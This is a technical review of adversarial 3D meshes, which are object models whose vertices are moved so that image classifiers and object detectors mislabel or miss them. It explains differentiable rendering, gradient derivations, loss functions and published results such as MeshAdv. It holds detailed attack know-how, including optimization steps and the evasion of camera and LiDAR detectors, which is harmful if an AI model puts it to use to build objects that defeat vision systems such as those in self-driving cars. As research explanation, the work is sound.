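# Adversarial 3D meshes: fooling image classifiers and object detectors by moving vertices

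## Background: 3D models, rendered images and attacks through shape

An adversarial 3D mesh is a digital model of an object whose shape an attacker has altered slightly so that a vision network makes a mistake about pictures of it. For example, a person still sees an aeroplane, but the network labels it a bicycle or fails to detect it. The attacker moves the corner points of the small triangles that make up the model's surface, and does not have to change its colours. Adversarial meshes are a kind of adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. The main tool for making them, the differentiable renderer, comes from computer graphics. The best-known example is *MeshAdv*, by Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2019), who altered models of everyday objects in this way and tested them on image classifiers and an object detector.

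### From a mesh to a picture

Suppose the object is a plain grey aeroplane. Xiao and colleagues write such a model as S = (V, F, T). V is the list of vertices v₁, …, vₙ, each a point with three coordinates. F is the list of faces: an entry such as (12, 13, 40) means that vertices 12, 13 and 40 are the corners of one triangle. T holds one colour per triangle, so for this aeroplane it is the same grey over and over. (Graphics programs more often wrap a whole image around the surface. One colour per triangle is a simplification.)

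An attack on shape changes only V. It replaces each vertex vᵢ with vᵢ + Δvᵢ, where the vertex displacement Δvᵢ is a short vector from the old position to the new one. Because F is unchanged, every triangle keeps its neighbours. The original model is called the pristine mesh, and the changed model is called an adversarial mesh if it produces the error the attacker wanted.

A network that works on images never receives S. It receives a picture, which depends on the camera and the light as well as on the object:

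I = R(S; P, L)

Here R is the renderer, the program that draws the scene, and I is the image. The camera P consists of four numbers: its distance from the object and its azimuth, elevation and tilt angles. The lighting L consists of one or more distant lights, each with a direction and a colour, plus an ambient light that reaches every surface equally.

For each triangle, R first finds the face normal, the unit vector perpendicular to the triangle, and compares it with the direction of each light. Each light brightens the triangle in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two, so the effect is strongest when the triangle faces the light directly. A triangle that faces away from every light gets only ambient light. This rule, called Lambertian shading, describes matt surfaces, which look equally bright from every camera position. The renderer then multiplies the brightness by the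 triangle's colour in T, projects all the triangles onto the image plane and keeps the one nearest the camera at each pixel. Real objects also cast shadows and reflect light onto one another, but the renderer that Xiao and colleagues used for their optimization ignores both effects.

Changing a model's shape can change its rendered image even if its paint stays the same. If a triangle on the wing has its normal at 45° to the only light, its brightness is cos 45°, about 0.71. Raising one corner so that the normal tilts 5° towards the light increases the brightness to cos 40°, about 0.77, so the triangle looks 8% brighter although its paint is the same grey. The neighbouring triangles that share the corner change as well. If the vertex is at the wing tip, the silhouette also moves, and a few pixels switch from sky to aeroplane or back.

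### Network outputs and attack goals

A classifier takes the whole image and returns a probability for each class it knows. The class with the highest probability is its answer, here "airliner". A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and users normally discard boxes whose score falls below a threshold. A detector can therefore fail in ways that a classifier cannot, by putting a box in the wrong place or by giving an object a score so low that its box is discarded. An attack that aims for the second failure is called a disappearance attack. The object that disappears can be the altered mesh or something next to it, such as a table or a chair.

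An image counts as an adversarial example only if the network was right before the attack. Researchers therefore usually start with pictures that the network classifies correctly, and the success rate is the share of these on which the attack works. A targeted attack must make the network label the grey aeroplane as one particular wrong class, such as "hammerhead". An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any class other than the true one, which is much easier to achieve when there are hundreds of classes.

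How the attacker searches depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute how each input affects the output. In a black-box attack, they can at most feed the network inputs and observe its outputs. With rendered objects, the same distinction applies to the renderer R. An attacker may be able to inspect the network but not the renderer, or the renderer but not the network.

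In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked scenes drawn by Blender, a graphics program that does not supply derivatives. They estimated each derivative by nudging a scene parameter slightly up, then slightly down, and comparing the network's outputs, which takes two renderings per parameter. This was practical because their classification scenes had only 14 parameters (lighting, and the object's position, rotation and colour), and they could reduce the number of renderings by updating a random subset at each step. A mesh of 10,000 vertices has 30,000 coordinates, so one full estimate would take 60,000 renderings. A differentiable renderer avoids this because it also computes how each pixel changes when the scene changes.

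### Reasons to change the shape

In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker edits pixels directly. Outside the laboratory, that requires access to the data somewhere between the camera and the network. An attacker who alters the object needs no such access, because the camera records the altered shape. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) argued in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* that pixels measure light that has interacted with geometry, so a limit on how much each pixel's value may change has little to do with how real images vary. A defence trained on such attacks may therefore protect a network only against images that no camera would take.

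Zeng and colleagues tested part of this complaint. They took successful pixel attacks and searched for changes in surface normals, lighting and material that would reproduce the same altered images. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, the wrong label survived in only 8 cases from a set of 233 images, and in the great majority the true label returned. The search may have missed solutions, and they call their rendering model imperfect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that an attacker could succeed by finding an ordinary pixel attack first and then looking for an object to match it, instead of searching over objects from the start.

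Paint is the obvious alternative to changing an object's shape, and it also works through the camera. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how researchers moved from flat printed patches, which tend to fail as the camera moves round an object, to patterns that cover a whole vehicle. Such a pattern would be conspicuous on the grey aeroplane. Xiao and colleagues had another objection to paint. It leaves an object's 3D shape features intact, and they suggested, but did not show, that a defence could use those features. This explains why they chose test objects with rich shapes and little surface pattern. Paint still has one practical advantage, because someone can respray or wrap an existing object, whereas changing its shape usually means making it again.

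Another reason to attack through shape is that some sensors do not detect colour. LiDAR, which many self-driving cars carry, measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Moving an object's surface moves the measured points and also changes the camera image, so an attacker can use shape, unlike colour, to affect both sensors. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) uses the same unknowns as a camera attack, one displacement Δvᵢ for each vertex of a mesh. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which Cao and colleagues 3D-printed shapes that interfere with LiDAR. *AdvMTO* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks that some use one surface against both sensors. An aeroplane whose shape fools a camera network will not necessarily fool a LiDAR detector, so the attacker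 would have to include both sensors in the search.

### The price: pixels that move together

In exchange for these advantages, the attacker has less freedom than someone who edits the image directly and can brighten one pixel while darkening the next. Moving a vertex changes every triangle that meets there, and therefore every pixel those triangles cover. Changing the lighting is even less precise because it affects most of the picture.

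Zeng and colleagues measured this disadvantage using a differentiable renderer and 233 images of objects from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. They ran untargeted white-box attacks on AlexNet and on ResNet-34, a deeper classifier, and allowed no pixel to change by more than 18 brightness levels, presumably out of 255. In the table, "change" is the typical difference per pixel between the original and altered images, in thousandths, with each colour channel scaled from 0 to 1.

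| What the attack may alter | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: change | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 |

Attacks succeed less often when each parameter affects more of the image. Changing surface normals works nearly as well as changing pixels, but with about twice the visible change, while changing lighting or material works badly. The gap between pixel attacks and scene changes was far wider with Blender, where the attack could not use gradients or normals. Against AlexNet, pixel attacks succeeded on 99 of 102 pictures and scene changes on 14. Against ResNet-34, pixel attacks succeeded on all 102 and scene changes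 on 6.

The figure for surface normals probably overstates how well attacks through shape work. Zeng and colleagues altered a normal map instead of a mesh. A normal map is a 2D image that stores a surface direction at each pixel of one view, so the attack was almost as local as pixel editing, and the camera had to stay fixed. The procedure also doesn't require neighbouring directions to form a surface that could exist. Moving the vertices of an aeroplane mesh gives an attacker less freedom, because each vertex alters several triangles at once, in every view that shows them. The result is always a surface, though it may be irregular.

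### The first papers

Attacks moved from normal maps to vertices in 2018. That August, Liu and colleagues posted their paper, first titled *Adversarial Geometry and Lighting using a Differentiable Renderer*. Their renderer computes its derivatives from exact formulas, under simplifying assumptions much like those above, and they used it to change either the lighting or the vertex positions. In one example, they moved points on the surface of a loggerhead turtle, and a classifier that had recognized the turtle then labelled it an assault rifle. This turtle is easily confused with the 3D-printed one by Athalye and colleagues, which a network also classified as a rifle. The printed turtle fooled the network through the colours on its shell, and Liu and colleagues group it with attacks on texture.

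They also compared their method with that of Zeng and colleagues, whose differentiable renderer was a neural network trained to imitate image formation. They objected that such a renderer is biased towards the style of its training images, and reported that that method took 12 minutes on average to find an adversarial example, while their own took a few seconds.

Xiao and colleagues followed in October 2018 with *Realistic Adversarial Examples in 3D Meshes*, later retitled *MeshAdv*. The following comparisons with earlier work are their own. They argue that Zeng and colleagues' method of changing 2D normal maps under a fixed projection limits what an attacker can alter and may imply implausible shapes. They say their own changes are harder to notice than those of Liu and colleagues, and that, unlike Liu and colleagues, they used a publicly available renderer instead of a custom one, attacked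 object detectors as well as classifiers, and tested their meshes in a second, photorealistic renderer. They add that an attacker outdoors can hardly control the light.

The objection to normal maps holds, since Zeng and colleagues state that their camera is fixed and known in advance. The contrast with Liu and colleagues is weaker. Xiao's and Liu's groups both moved mesh vertices along gradients from a differentiable renderer, Liu's two months earlier, and the remark about lighting does not apply to Liu's experiments on geometry. Each group counted its own choice of renderer as a strength. Xiao and colleagues used the Neural Mesh Renderer of Kato and colleagues, which Liu's paper had criticized for approximating both the image and its derivatives. The clear addition in *MeshAdv* was the breadth of its tests.

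Few researchers have followed this route. In *RenderBender*, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 28 works on adversarial attacks and differentiable rendering, 24 of which present attacks. They counted 15 attacks on texture, 7 on geometry, 5 on the object's pose, 2 on lighting and 1 on sensors, with some works counted more than once. They say texture attacks are the most common because the field began with 2D images.

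Of the seven works that Hull and colleagues discuss under geometry, only two, by Liu and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues (*MeshAdv*), move the vertices of an ordinary mesh to fool a network that takes only camera images as input. Of the other five, one fills a scene with artificial rain or snow to mislead motion estimates, one targets LiDAR alone, two target systems that combine sensors, and one builds its objects with a neural radiance field, a network that stores a scene's colours and densities. The survey is a selection, mostly from leading conferences, and it stops in 2024. Later papers do not suggest that mesh attacks have since become much more common. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) still describes studies of attacks in 3D as uncommon beside those in 2D, and several of the newer attacks that *AdvMTO* lists use Gaussian splatting instead of meshes. Gaussian splatting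 represents an object as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and lets the attacker adjust appearance and geometry together.

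## How an error in the image is traced back to a vertex

An attacker who wants a network to mislabel the grey aeroplane has to choose thousands of vertex displacements at once. For each vertex, the attacker needs to know which small move would bring the network closer to the mistake. The loss C is a number that falls as the network gets closer, for example as the probability of "hammerhead" rises. Software for neural networks already computes ∂C/∂I, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens. It uses back-propagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the network's output back to its input. A differentiable renderer continues the calculation from the input image's pixels to triangle colours, then to face normals and finally to vertices.

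### From pixels to face normals

In the supplement to *MeshAdv*, Xiao and colleagues give a formula for each step of their renderer. For a triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, the face normal is the cross product of two edges, divided by its own length:

n = (v₁ − v₂) × (v₂ − v₃) / ‖(v₁ − v₂) × (v₂ − v₃)‖

The cross product of two vectors is perpendicular to both, and the division gives it length 1. The Lambertian rule then gives the shading:

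s = a + Σ l_c max(l_d · n, 0)

Here a is the ambient light, and each distant light has a colour l_c and a unit vector l_d that points towards it. The dot product l_d · n is the cosine in the Lambertian rule, and the maximum sets it to zero when the triangle faces away from the light. The triangle's colour is this shading times its reflectance t, its entry in the colour list T, separately for red, green and blue:

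c = t ∘ s

Every pixel that shows the triangle then has the colour c, with a cap at the brightest value the image can hold.

To trace the error back to the normal, suppose the normal changes by a small vector dn. For each light that the triangle faces, the colour changes by t ∘ l_c (l_d · dn). The change in the loss is this colour change multiplied by ∂C/∂I and summed over all the pixels that show the triangle. These pixels share a single colour, so their contributions can cancel. If the loss would fall when the left half brightens and the right half darkens, the sum may be close to zero, and tilting the triangle would then barely change the loss.

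Some triangles contribute nothing through shading. A triangle that faces away from every light stays at the ambient level when it tilts slightly, and one at the brightness cap stays at the cap. Xiao and colleagues placed their single distant light within 60° of the camera's direction, so few visible triangles faced away from it. On a sphere, at least three quarters of the visible disc would be lit.

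### From normals to vertices

Liu and colleagues write the whole update in one line:

V ← V − γ (∂C/∂I)(∂I/∂N)(∂N/∂V)

N stands for all the face normals, and γ is the step size. The minus sign moves the vertices in the direction that lowers the loss. After each step, the program renders the altered mesh and recomputes the derivatives.

The middle factor, ∂I/∂N, depends on the lighting model. Liu and colleagues let light arrive from the whole surroundings and describe it with 49 numbers per colour channel. These are the coefficients of spherical harmonics, smooth patterns on a sphere that work much like the waves in a Fourier series. The last factor depends only on the triangle. For one face normal n and one corner v, their paper gives

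∂n/∂v = h nᵀ / ‖h‖²

where h is the height vector, the shortest vector from the opposite edge to the corner.

This formula has the wrong sign. If a triangle lies flat on a table with its normal pointing straight up, one edge on the west side and the opposite corner to the east, then the vector h, which points to that corner, points east. When the corner is lifted by a small distance δ, the triangle slopes upwards to the east, so its normal leans west by an angle of about δ/‖h‖. The printed formula gives a lean of the right size but towards the east, so the derivative should be −h nᵀ/‖h‖². The error is presumably in the paper and not in the program, because the attacks worked, and a program with the wrong sign would have moved the vertices in a direction that raised the loss.

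The factor nᵀ in the formula keeps only the part of the move perpendicular to the triangle, so sliding a corner within the triangle's plane changes the outline but not the shading. The formula also divides by the triangle's height, so the same lift tilts a small triangle more than a large one.

Both groups scaled their models to fit between −1 and 1, so on a 40-metre aeroplane that fills this range, 0.001 is 2 cm. If the attacker lifts one corner of a triangle of height 0.01 by 0.001, the normal tilts by 5.7°, the angle whose tangent is 0.1. Suppose the only light is at 45° to the normal and the normal tilts away from it. The angle grows to 50.7° and the brightness falls from 0.71 to 0.63, about 10%. In a triangle of height 0.1, the same lift tilts the normal by only 0.57° and reduces the brightness by about 1%.

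The effect of a tilt also depends on the lighting. A triangle that faces the light directly loses only 0.5% of its brightness from a tilt of 5.7°, because the cosine is almost flat near zero degrees. Ambient light also weakens the effect. If a and l_c are both 0.5, the 10% fall shrinks to about 4%. Under an evenly overcast sky, an attack through shading would change the image very little.

On a flat part of the wing, lifting a vertex turns the triangles around it into a low tent. The side towards the light brightens and the far side darkens by a similar amount, so the average brightness over the tent hardly changes. Small displacements therefore produce fine patterns of light and dark more easily than they change the brightness of a whole area. To tilt a whole panel of width 0.2 through 5.7°, the attacker would have to raise one side by 0.02, twenty times the lift in the example.

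### Finer meshes, and where the vertices move

Both groups refined their meshes before attacking them. Liu and colleagues increased each mesh to more than 10,000 vertices to give the attack more degrees of freedom. Xiao and colleagues used MeshLab, a mesh-processing program, to cover the surface evenly with more triangles. With more triangles, each one also covers fewer pixels, so fewer contributions cancel.

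A finer mesh also helps the attack because, by the tilt formula, the same displacement tilts a smaller triangle more. A sphere of radius 1 with 10,000 vertices has about 20,000 triangles, each roughly 0.033 high. In one test, Liu and colleagues limited displacements to 0.002 along each axis. Lifting a vertex by that much tilts such a triangle by 3.5° and, with the light at 45°, changes its brightness by about 6%. On a sphere of the same size with 642 vertices, the triangles are about 0.13 high, and the same lift changes the brightness by only 1.5%. Quadrupling the number of vertices halves the height of the triangles and doubles the tilt. But a fine mesh also makes it easy to produce a rough, spiky surface, so attacks add penalties such as the Laplacian loss.

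Xiao and colleagues also coloured each adversarial mesh by how far its vertices had moved and viewed it from both the attack's camera and a fixed angle. The largest displacements were concentrated near the camera and in regions of high curvature, such as edges. Their explanation is that moving a vertex there greatly changes the normals, and therefore the shading.

Nearness to the camera matters because a triangle at half the distance covers about four times as many pixels, and its derivative is a sum over those pixels. Curvature does not appear in the tilt formula, but it affects which moves tilt the triangles around a vertex. On a flat surface, those triangles all have the same normal, and moving the vertex within the plane tilts none of them. Where two flat surfaces meet at a sharp edge, only a move along the edge leaves both sets of normals unchanged. At a corner where three surfaces meet,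 every move tilts at least one of the triangles. The optimizer therefore has more useful directions to choose from at edges and corners than on a flat panel.

The evidence for this pattern is visual. Xiao and colleagues show displacement and curvature side by side for one object, but they do not report a correlation or test whether an attack confined to the high-curvature regions would still succeed. A close-up of the tail fin of an aeroplane misclassified as a bicycle also shows neighbouring vertices moving in similar directions, which they attribute to the Laplacian loss.

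### The silhouette

As a vertex moves, shading changes smoothly, but pixels at the object's outline change abruptly. An ordinary renderer gives each pixel the colour of the nearest triangle at the pixel's centre. Suppose a pixel shows sky of brightness 0.9, and the tip of a wing of brightness 0.4 must move 0.3 pixels to the right for its edge to reach that pixel's centre. The pixel stays at 0.9 during the move, then drops at once to 0.4. Its derivative is zero before and after the jump and undefined at the jump. Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*, identify this as the reason back-propagation cannot reach the vertices through an ordinary renderer when the triangle colours are fixed.

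The term "differentiable renderer" is therefore a little misleading. *GenDR* (2022) points out that ordinary renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere, but their derivatives may not be useful. Most renderers called differentiable still have points where they are not.

A fuller version of the chain rule shows what is missing. It comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*. (The first author is Shichen Liu, not the Hsueh-Ti Derek Liu whose group altered the turtle.)

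∂I/∂M = (∂I/∂U)(∂U/∂M) + (∂I/∂Z)(∂Z/∂M) + (∂I/∂N)(∂N/∂M)

M is the mesh, U the positions of its vertices in the image, Z their depths and N the normals. An ordinary renderer can supply every factor except ∂I/∂U and ∂I/∂Z, which describe how position and depth affect which triangle a pixel shows.

Hsueh-Ti Derek Liu and colleagues keep only the term with the normals and ignore changes in the outline. They argue that an infinitesimal move does not change which triangle a pixel shows. This is correct for the derivative, but an attack takes steps of finite size, so the outline does shift. The shift can be small. Their images were 2 or 3 units wide, so a displacement of 0.002 moves an edge by about a fifth of a pixel in a 224-pixel picture, the usual input size for their classifier. Since these attacks succeeded, gradients through shading alone must be enough to fool a classifier. However, the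 attacker cannot use them to reshape the outline on purpose. The method would therefore have little effect on an aeroplane that appears as a dark shape against a bright sky, because there is little shading to change.

In return, the method is fast and needs little memory. Liu and colleagues report that it handled more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR, a differentiable renderer from 2014, ran out of memory above 3,500. With three coordinates per vertex, 3,500 variables describe fewer than 1,200 vertices, far too few for the refined meshes. Liu and colleagues list derivatives for changes in visibility as future work.

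The Neural Mesh Renderer of Kato and colleagues, which Xiao's group used, draws the usual sharp image but, when computing gradients, substitutes an invented derivative that treats a pixel's sudden change as gradual. In the example, the pixel would change by −0.5 if the vertex moved 0.3 pixels, so the renderer uses −0.5/0.3, or about −1.7 per pixel of movement. It passes this value back only if the change would reduce the loss. If a brighter pixel would reduce the loss, the value becomes zero, because moving the dark wing over bright sky can only darken the pixel. For a pixel already inside the triangle, the renderer calculates the effect of the edge crossing it from each side and adds the two results. It passes nothing back where another surface hides the crossing point.

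This lets an attack use the outline as well as the shading, and the network still receives an image without artificial blur. But the derivative is not the true derivative of the rendered image, so a step along it can fail to lower the loss. For instance, the derivative grows without limit as the edge approaches the pixel's centre, although the jump stays the same size. Shichen Liu and colleagues warn that this mismatch can make an optimization behave unpredictably. A search that renders the mesh again after every step can recover from some of these errors, and the high success rates of *MeshAdv* suggest that they did little harm there. Xiao and colleagues do not separate the outline's contribution to that success from the shading's.

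**Softening the image.** The Soft Rasterizer changes the image instead of inventing a derivative. It gives every triangle a degree of coverage D at every pixel:

D = sigmoid(±d²/σ)

Here d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, with a plus sign inside the triangle and a minus sign outside. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so D is 0.5 on the edge, approaches 1 well inside the triangle and falls towards 0 outside. The renderer then blends the colours of all the triangles, giving more weight to those with high coverage and those nearer the camera. A second setting, γ, controls how strongly the nearest triangle dominates. As σ and γ shrink towards zero, the result approaches an ordinary image.

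Every triangle contributes to every pixel, so gradients also reach hidden triangles and the depths of vertices. In the Neural Mesh Renderer, they reach neither. This reach is limited in practice, because with the default σ of 0.0001, coverage falls to 0.27 at a distance of 0.01 outside a triangle's edge and to 0.02 at twice that distance. For difficult problems, Shichen Liu and colleagues therefore start with a blurred, partly transparent image and sharpen it in five stages.

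They compared the two renderers by recovering the rotation of a coloured cube from its picture, starting from 100 random positions. The mean error was 93.4° with the Neural Mesh Renderer and 82.8° with theirs, compared with 126.5° for random guesses. When both used a gradual schedule (for the Neural Mesh Renderer, images of increasing resolution), the errors fell to 80.9° and 63.6°. The advantage is real, but it is weaker evidence about attacks, which start from a mesh that is already nearly right and move each vertex only slightly. Softening may also lead the attacker to a mesh that fools the network only while the image is blurred, so the final mesh needs testing in a sharp image.

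**Sampling the edges.** A real camera has no such jump, because each of its pixels collects light over a small area. As the wing's edge crosses a pixel, the average brightness falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.4. The derivative is −0.5 per pixel of movement while the edge is inside the pixel and zero otherwise. This derivative is hard to compute because a ray tracer, a program that follows light paths through the scene, estimates the average from random samples. Each sample hits either wing or sky, and differentiating its colour does not account for the boundary's movement.

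Li and colleagues solved this in 2018 with a method called edge sampling, which is also part of Li's 2019 dissertation, *Differentiable Visual Computing*. The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) explains that the program takes ordinary samples for the smooth parts of the picture and extra samples at the edges to capture the change there. Li recalls first trying several approximations that worked in many cases but always failed in some special case. He describes the resulting program as, to his knowledge, the first general-purpose differentiable ray tracer to handle both the full physics of light transport and such jumps, and he lists adversarial examples among its prototype uses.

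Edge sampling gives an attacker the most faithful gradient of the four approaches, but it renders more slowly and introduces some random noise. *Multi-view Image-based Hand Geometry Refinement using Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing* (2021) compared Li's ray tracer with a rasterizer, the faster kind of renderer that projects triangles onto the image. Each was used to fit a model of a hand to pictures from several cameras, with everything else kept the same. Ray tracing was significantly more effective but needed more computation. This result also concerns reconstruction, not attacks.

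A later method by Loubet and colleagues avoids sampling edges by changing the variables of the integrals so that the jumps no longer move. According to *Differentiable Rendering*, it is efficient but does not support perfect mirrors or lights concentrated in a single point or direction. The distant light in *MeshAdv* is concentrated in a single direction, so an attacker using this method would have to replace it with a light of some width.

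### Shadows, reflected light and gloss

Because both groups used renderers that leave out shadows, gloss and light reflected between surfaces, their gradients miss effects that a camera would record.

Shadows matter most when the sun is low. When the sun is 10° above the surface of a wing, a ridge 0.001 high casts a shadow nearly 0.006 long, more than half the height of the small triangle in the earlier example. At 45°, the shadow is as long as the ridge is high. A mesh that depends on fine ridges may therefore look much as the renderer predicted at noon but quite different in the evening.

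Light reflected between surfaces mostly softens the pattern. For example, light reflected off a fuselage brightens the dark sides of bumps on the wing beside it, which reduces the contrast the attack relies on. The amount varies from place to place, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their lighting model, which treats every part of the object alike, cannot match such a scene exactly.

A slight bump can move a highlight a long way across a polished wing, because when a mirror turns by 5.7°, the ray it reflects can turn by twice as much. The shift also depends on the camera's position, while matt shading does not. People easily notice distorted highlights, such as those around a dent in a car door, so a displacement that is invisible on matt grey might be obvious on gloss paint.

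These omissions can weaken an attack in the real world, and they also limit what the attacker can find. Without shadows in the renderer, the gradient cannot lead to a bump that works by casting one. Li's ray tracer includes such effects in the gradient. Xiao and colleagues instead optimized with the simple renderer and then tested the finished meshes in a photorealistic one. Hull and colleagues observe that current methods vary little beyond basic light and camera settings and leave out shadows and differently shaped lights.

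### Renderers in current use

Hull and colleagues' survey, from late 2024, mentions three differentiable mesh renderers in connection with attacks: the Neural Mesh Renderer, PyTorch3D and Mitsuba. The Neural Mesh Renderer was also used for vehicle camouflage in 2022. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) describes how that open-source library separates the step that selects the triangles affecting each pixel from the step that computes the colours, so that users can replace either one. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues treated Mitsuba as a photorealistic renderer without derivatives, but Hull and colleagues list it as differentiable, so an attacker could in principle optimize through it directly.

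The survey is not reliable in every detail. It says two attacks used PyTorch3D, but the paper on one of them, by Zeng and colleagues, is older than the library. The survey clearly explains that researchers optimize attacks in a differentiable renderer and then test them in programs such as Blender, Unity or the driving simulator CARLA, which offer richer scenes but no gradients.

There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport* (2026) cites edge sampling, the Soft Rasterizer, reparameterization (Loubet and colleagues' approach) and path replay backpropagation, which differentiates light paths using constant memory. Rendering research still refers to these ideas, but a citation does not show that anyone uses them to attack networks. The newer attacks that use Gaussian splatting have no triangles, so the hard jump at a triangle's edge does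 not arise in the same form.

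## The attack objective and its results from one fixed viewpoint

To use a gradient, the attacker must first choose the quantity to lower. If the loss measured only the network's answer, the search could crumple the grey aeroplane until a person no longer recognized it either. Xiao and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of two terms:

L(S′) = L_adv(S′; g, y′) + λ L_perceptual(S′)

S′ is the adversarial mesh, g is the network, and y′ is a label the attacker chooses. The adversarial loss L_adv falls as the network gets closer to the desired mistake. The perceptual loss L_perceptual grows when neighbouring vertices move differently, which roughens the surface. The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two. At λ = 0, roughness is not penalised. At a very large λ, the vertices can hardly move except together, so the aeroplane keeps its shape and, most likely, its label.

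### One attack, step by step

Suppose the attacker wants a network to label the aeroplane a bicycle, as seen from one camera position under one light. The search then runs as follows:

1. The renderer draws the mesh with the camera P and the lighting L, which stay the same throughout. At the start, all displacements are zero.
2. The network converts the image into class probabilities, and the program computes L_adv from them.
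3. Back-propagation carries the derivative of L_adv through the network and the renderer to the vertices. The program adds λ times the derivative of the perceptual loss, which depends only on the displacements and needs no renderer.
4. An optimizer moves the vertices a small step, and the program returns to the first step with the new mesh.

Xiao and colleagues tried five values of λ and ran 1,000 of these iterations for each, so one attack takes about 5,000 renderings. Without a differentiable renderer, computing a single gradient for a fine mesh would take more than that.

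The optimizer in the last step is Adam, a standard choice for training neural networks. A plain gradient step, which Liu and colleagues use, moves each coordinate in proportion to its derivative. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each coordinate x, one of its derivative d and one of the derivative's square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)d

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)d²

x ← x − α m/√v

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the averages forget old values, and α is the step size. Adam also corrects m and v for starting at zero. With this correction, m/√v is +1 or −1 on the first step, so every coordinate with a non-zero derivative moves by the same distance α. A tail vertex that covers two pixels moves as far as a nose vertex that covers fifty. Later, a coordinate keeps moving by about α per step if its derivative keeps the same sign, and almost stops if the sign keeps changing.

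This helps an attack on a mesh, because derivatives vary greatly between triangles that fill much of the image and those that are small, distant or nearly edge-on. It also lets vertices that barely affect the image move early in the search, which is another reason to penalize roughness. Vertices on the far side of the aeroplane get no derivative from the image, so they start to move only when the perceptual loss pulls them along with their neighbours.

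**Choosing λ.** A good λ depends on the object, the view and the target label, so Xiao and colleagues chose it by binary search. They don't spell out the rule, but usually the program starts with the middle of a range, then tries a larger λ if the attack succeeds, to get a smoother mesh, or a smaller one if it fails. Each round halves the range, so five rounds narrow it to 1/32 of its original width. The attacker keeps the smoothest mesh that worked.

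The search therefore sets no upper limit on how far a vertex may move. When a target is hard to reach, λ falls and the optimizer can distort the mesh more. A high success rate could result from large distortions, so readers need to consider the rate together with the size of the distortions.

### Losses for a classifier

For a classifier, L_adv is a cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the desired answer. In its simplest form it is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the target class. If the target is "bicycle", the loss is 4.6 when p is 0.01, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

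Xiao and colleagues print a longer formula:

L_adv = y′ log g(I′) + (1 − y′) log(1 − g(I′))

I′ is the image of the adversarial mesh, and g(I′) is the list of class probabilities. y′ is a list with a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other class, and the loss is presumably the sum over all classes. The formula needs a minus sign in front if the attacker is to minimize it. As printed, it gets smaller as the probability of "bicycle" approaches zero, which is the opposite of the goal. The published conference version by Xiao and colleagues has the same formula. Their program cannot have had this error, because it reached its targets almost every time.

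With the sign corrected, the second term adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for every class other than the target. Suppose the target is "bicycle" and the network gives it a probability of 0.01, "airliner" 0.90, and all the other classes together 0.09. The target then contributes 4.6 to the loss, "airliner" contributes 2.3, and the rest contribute about 0.1 in total. Raising the probability of "bicycle" would lower that of "airliner" anyway, since the probabilities add up to 1, but the second term adds a separate penalty that is largest for the most probable wrong class.

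The network's label changes as soon as "bicycle" has the highest probability, which can happen well below 0.5. The loss continues to fall after that point, so unless the program stops early, the optimizer keeps raising that probability until a further increase would add more to the roughness penalty than it takes off the cross-entropy.

Liu and colleagues use a different loss, made of two cross-entropies:

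J = −CrossEntropy(f(I), L_d) + CrossEntropy(f(I), L_i)

Here f is the classifier, L_d is a label whose probability should decrease, and L_i is a label whose probability should increase. In their experiments, L_d is always the correct class. L_i is optional, and they choose it by hand when they use it.

Without L_i, the loss is log p, where p is now the probability of the correct class, and the attack is untargeted. A classifier computes probabilities from raw scores, one per class, using the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Differentiating log p shows that a step down the gradient lowers the correct class's score in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other score in proportion to that class's own probability. The increase therefore goes mostly to the second most probable class, which is often similar to the object.

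With L_i included, the denominators of the two probabilities cancel, and the loss is the correct class's raw score minus the target's. Since no other class appears in the loss, a third label can overtake both without affecting it.

Xiao and colleagues objected that the wrong labels in Liu's experiments seem close to the right ones, and gave jaguar and elephant as an example. The mathematics of the untargeted loss supports the general concern, but some of Liu's results do not fit it. The classifier recognized the original turtle with 67% confidence, but labelled the altered one an assault rifle with 87% confidence. It recognized the original banana with 99% confidence, but labelled the altered one a slug with 91% confidence and gave "banana" only 1%. Xiao and colleagues still have more systematic evidence, because they targeted every other class in their set instead of a few hand-picked ones.

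Liu's attack normally needs fewer than 10 iterations, while Xiao's uses up to 5,000. The difference is weak evidence of which gradient is better, because Liu's attack can stop at the first misclassification, has no roughness penalty to balance and does not search for λ. In many cases, any wrong label also counts as success.

### Success rates on seven kinds of object

Xiao and colleagues tested their attack on 3D models from PASCAL3D+, a computer-vision collection of 3D shapes, in seven classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa. Each shape had one uniform colour. The two networks, DenseNet and Inception-v3, were trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Xiao and colleagues matched the seven shape classes to the corresponding ImageNet labels.

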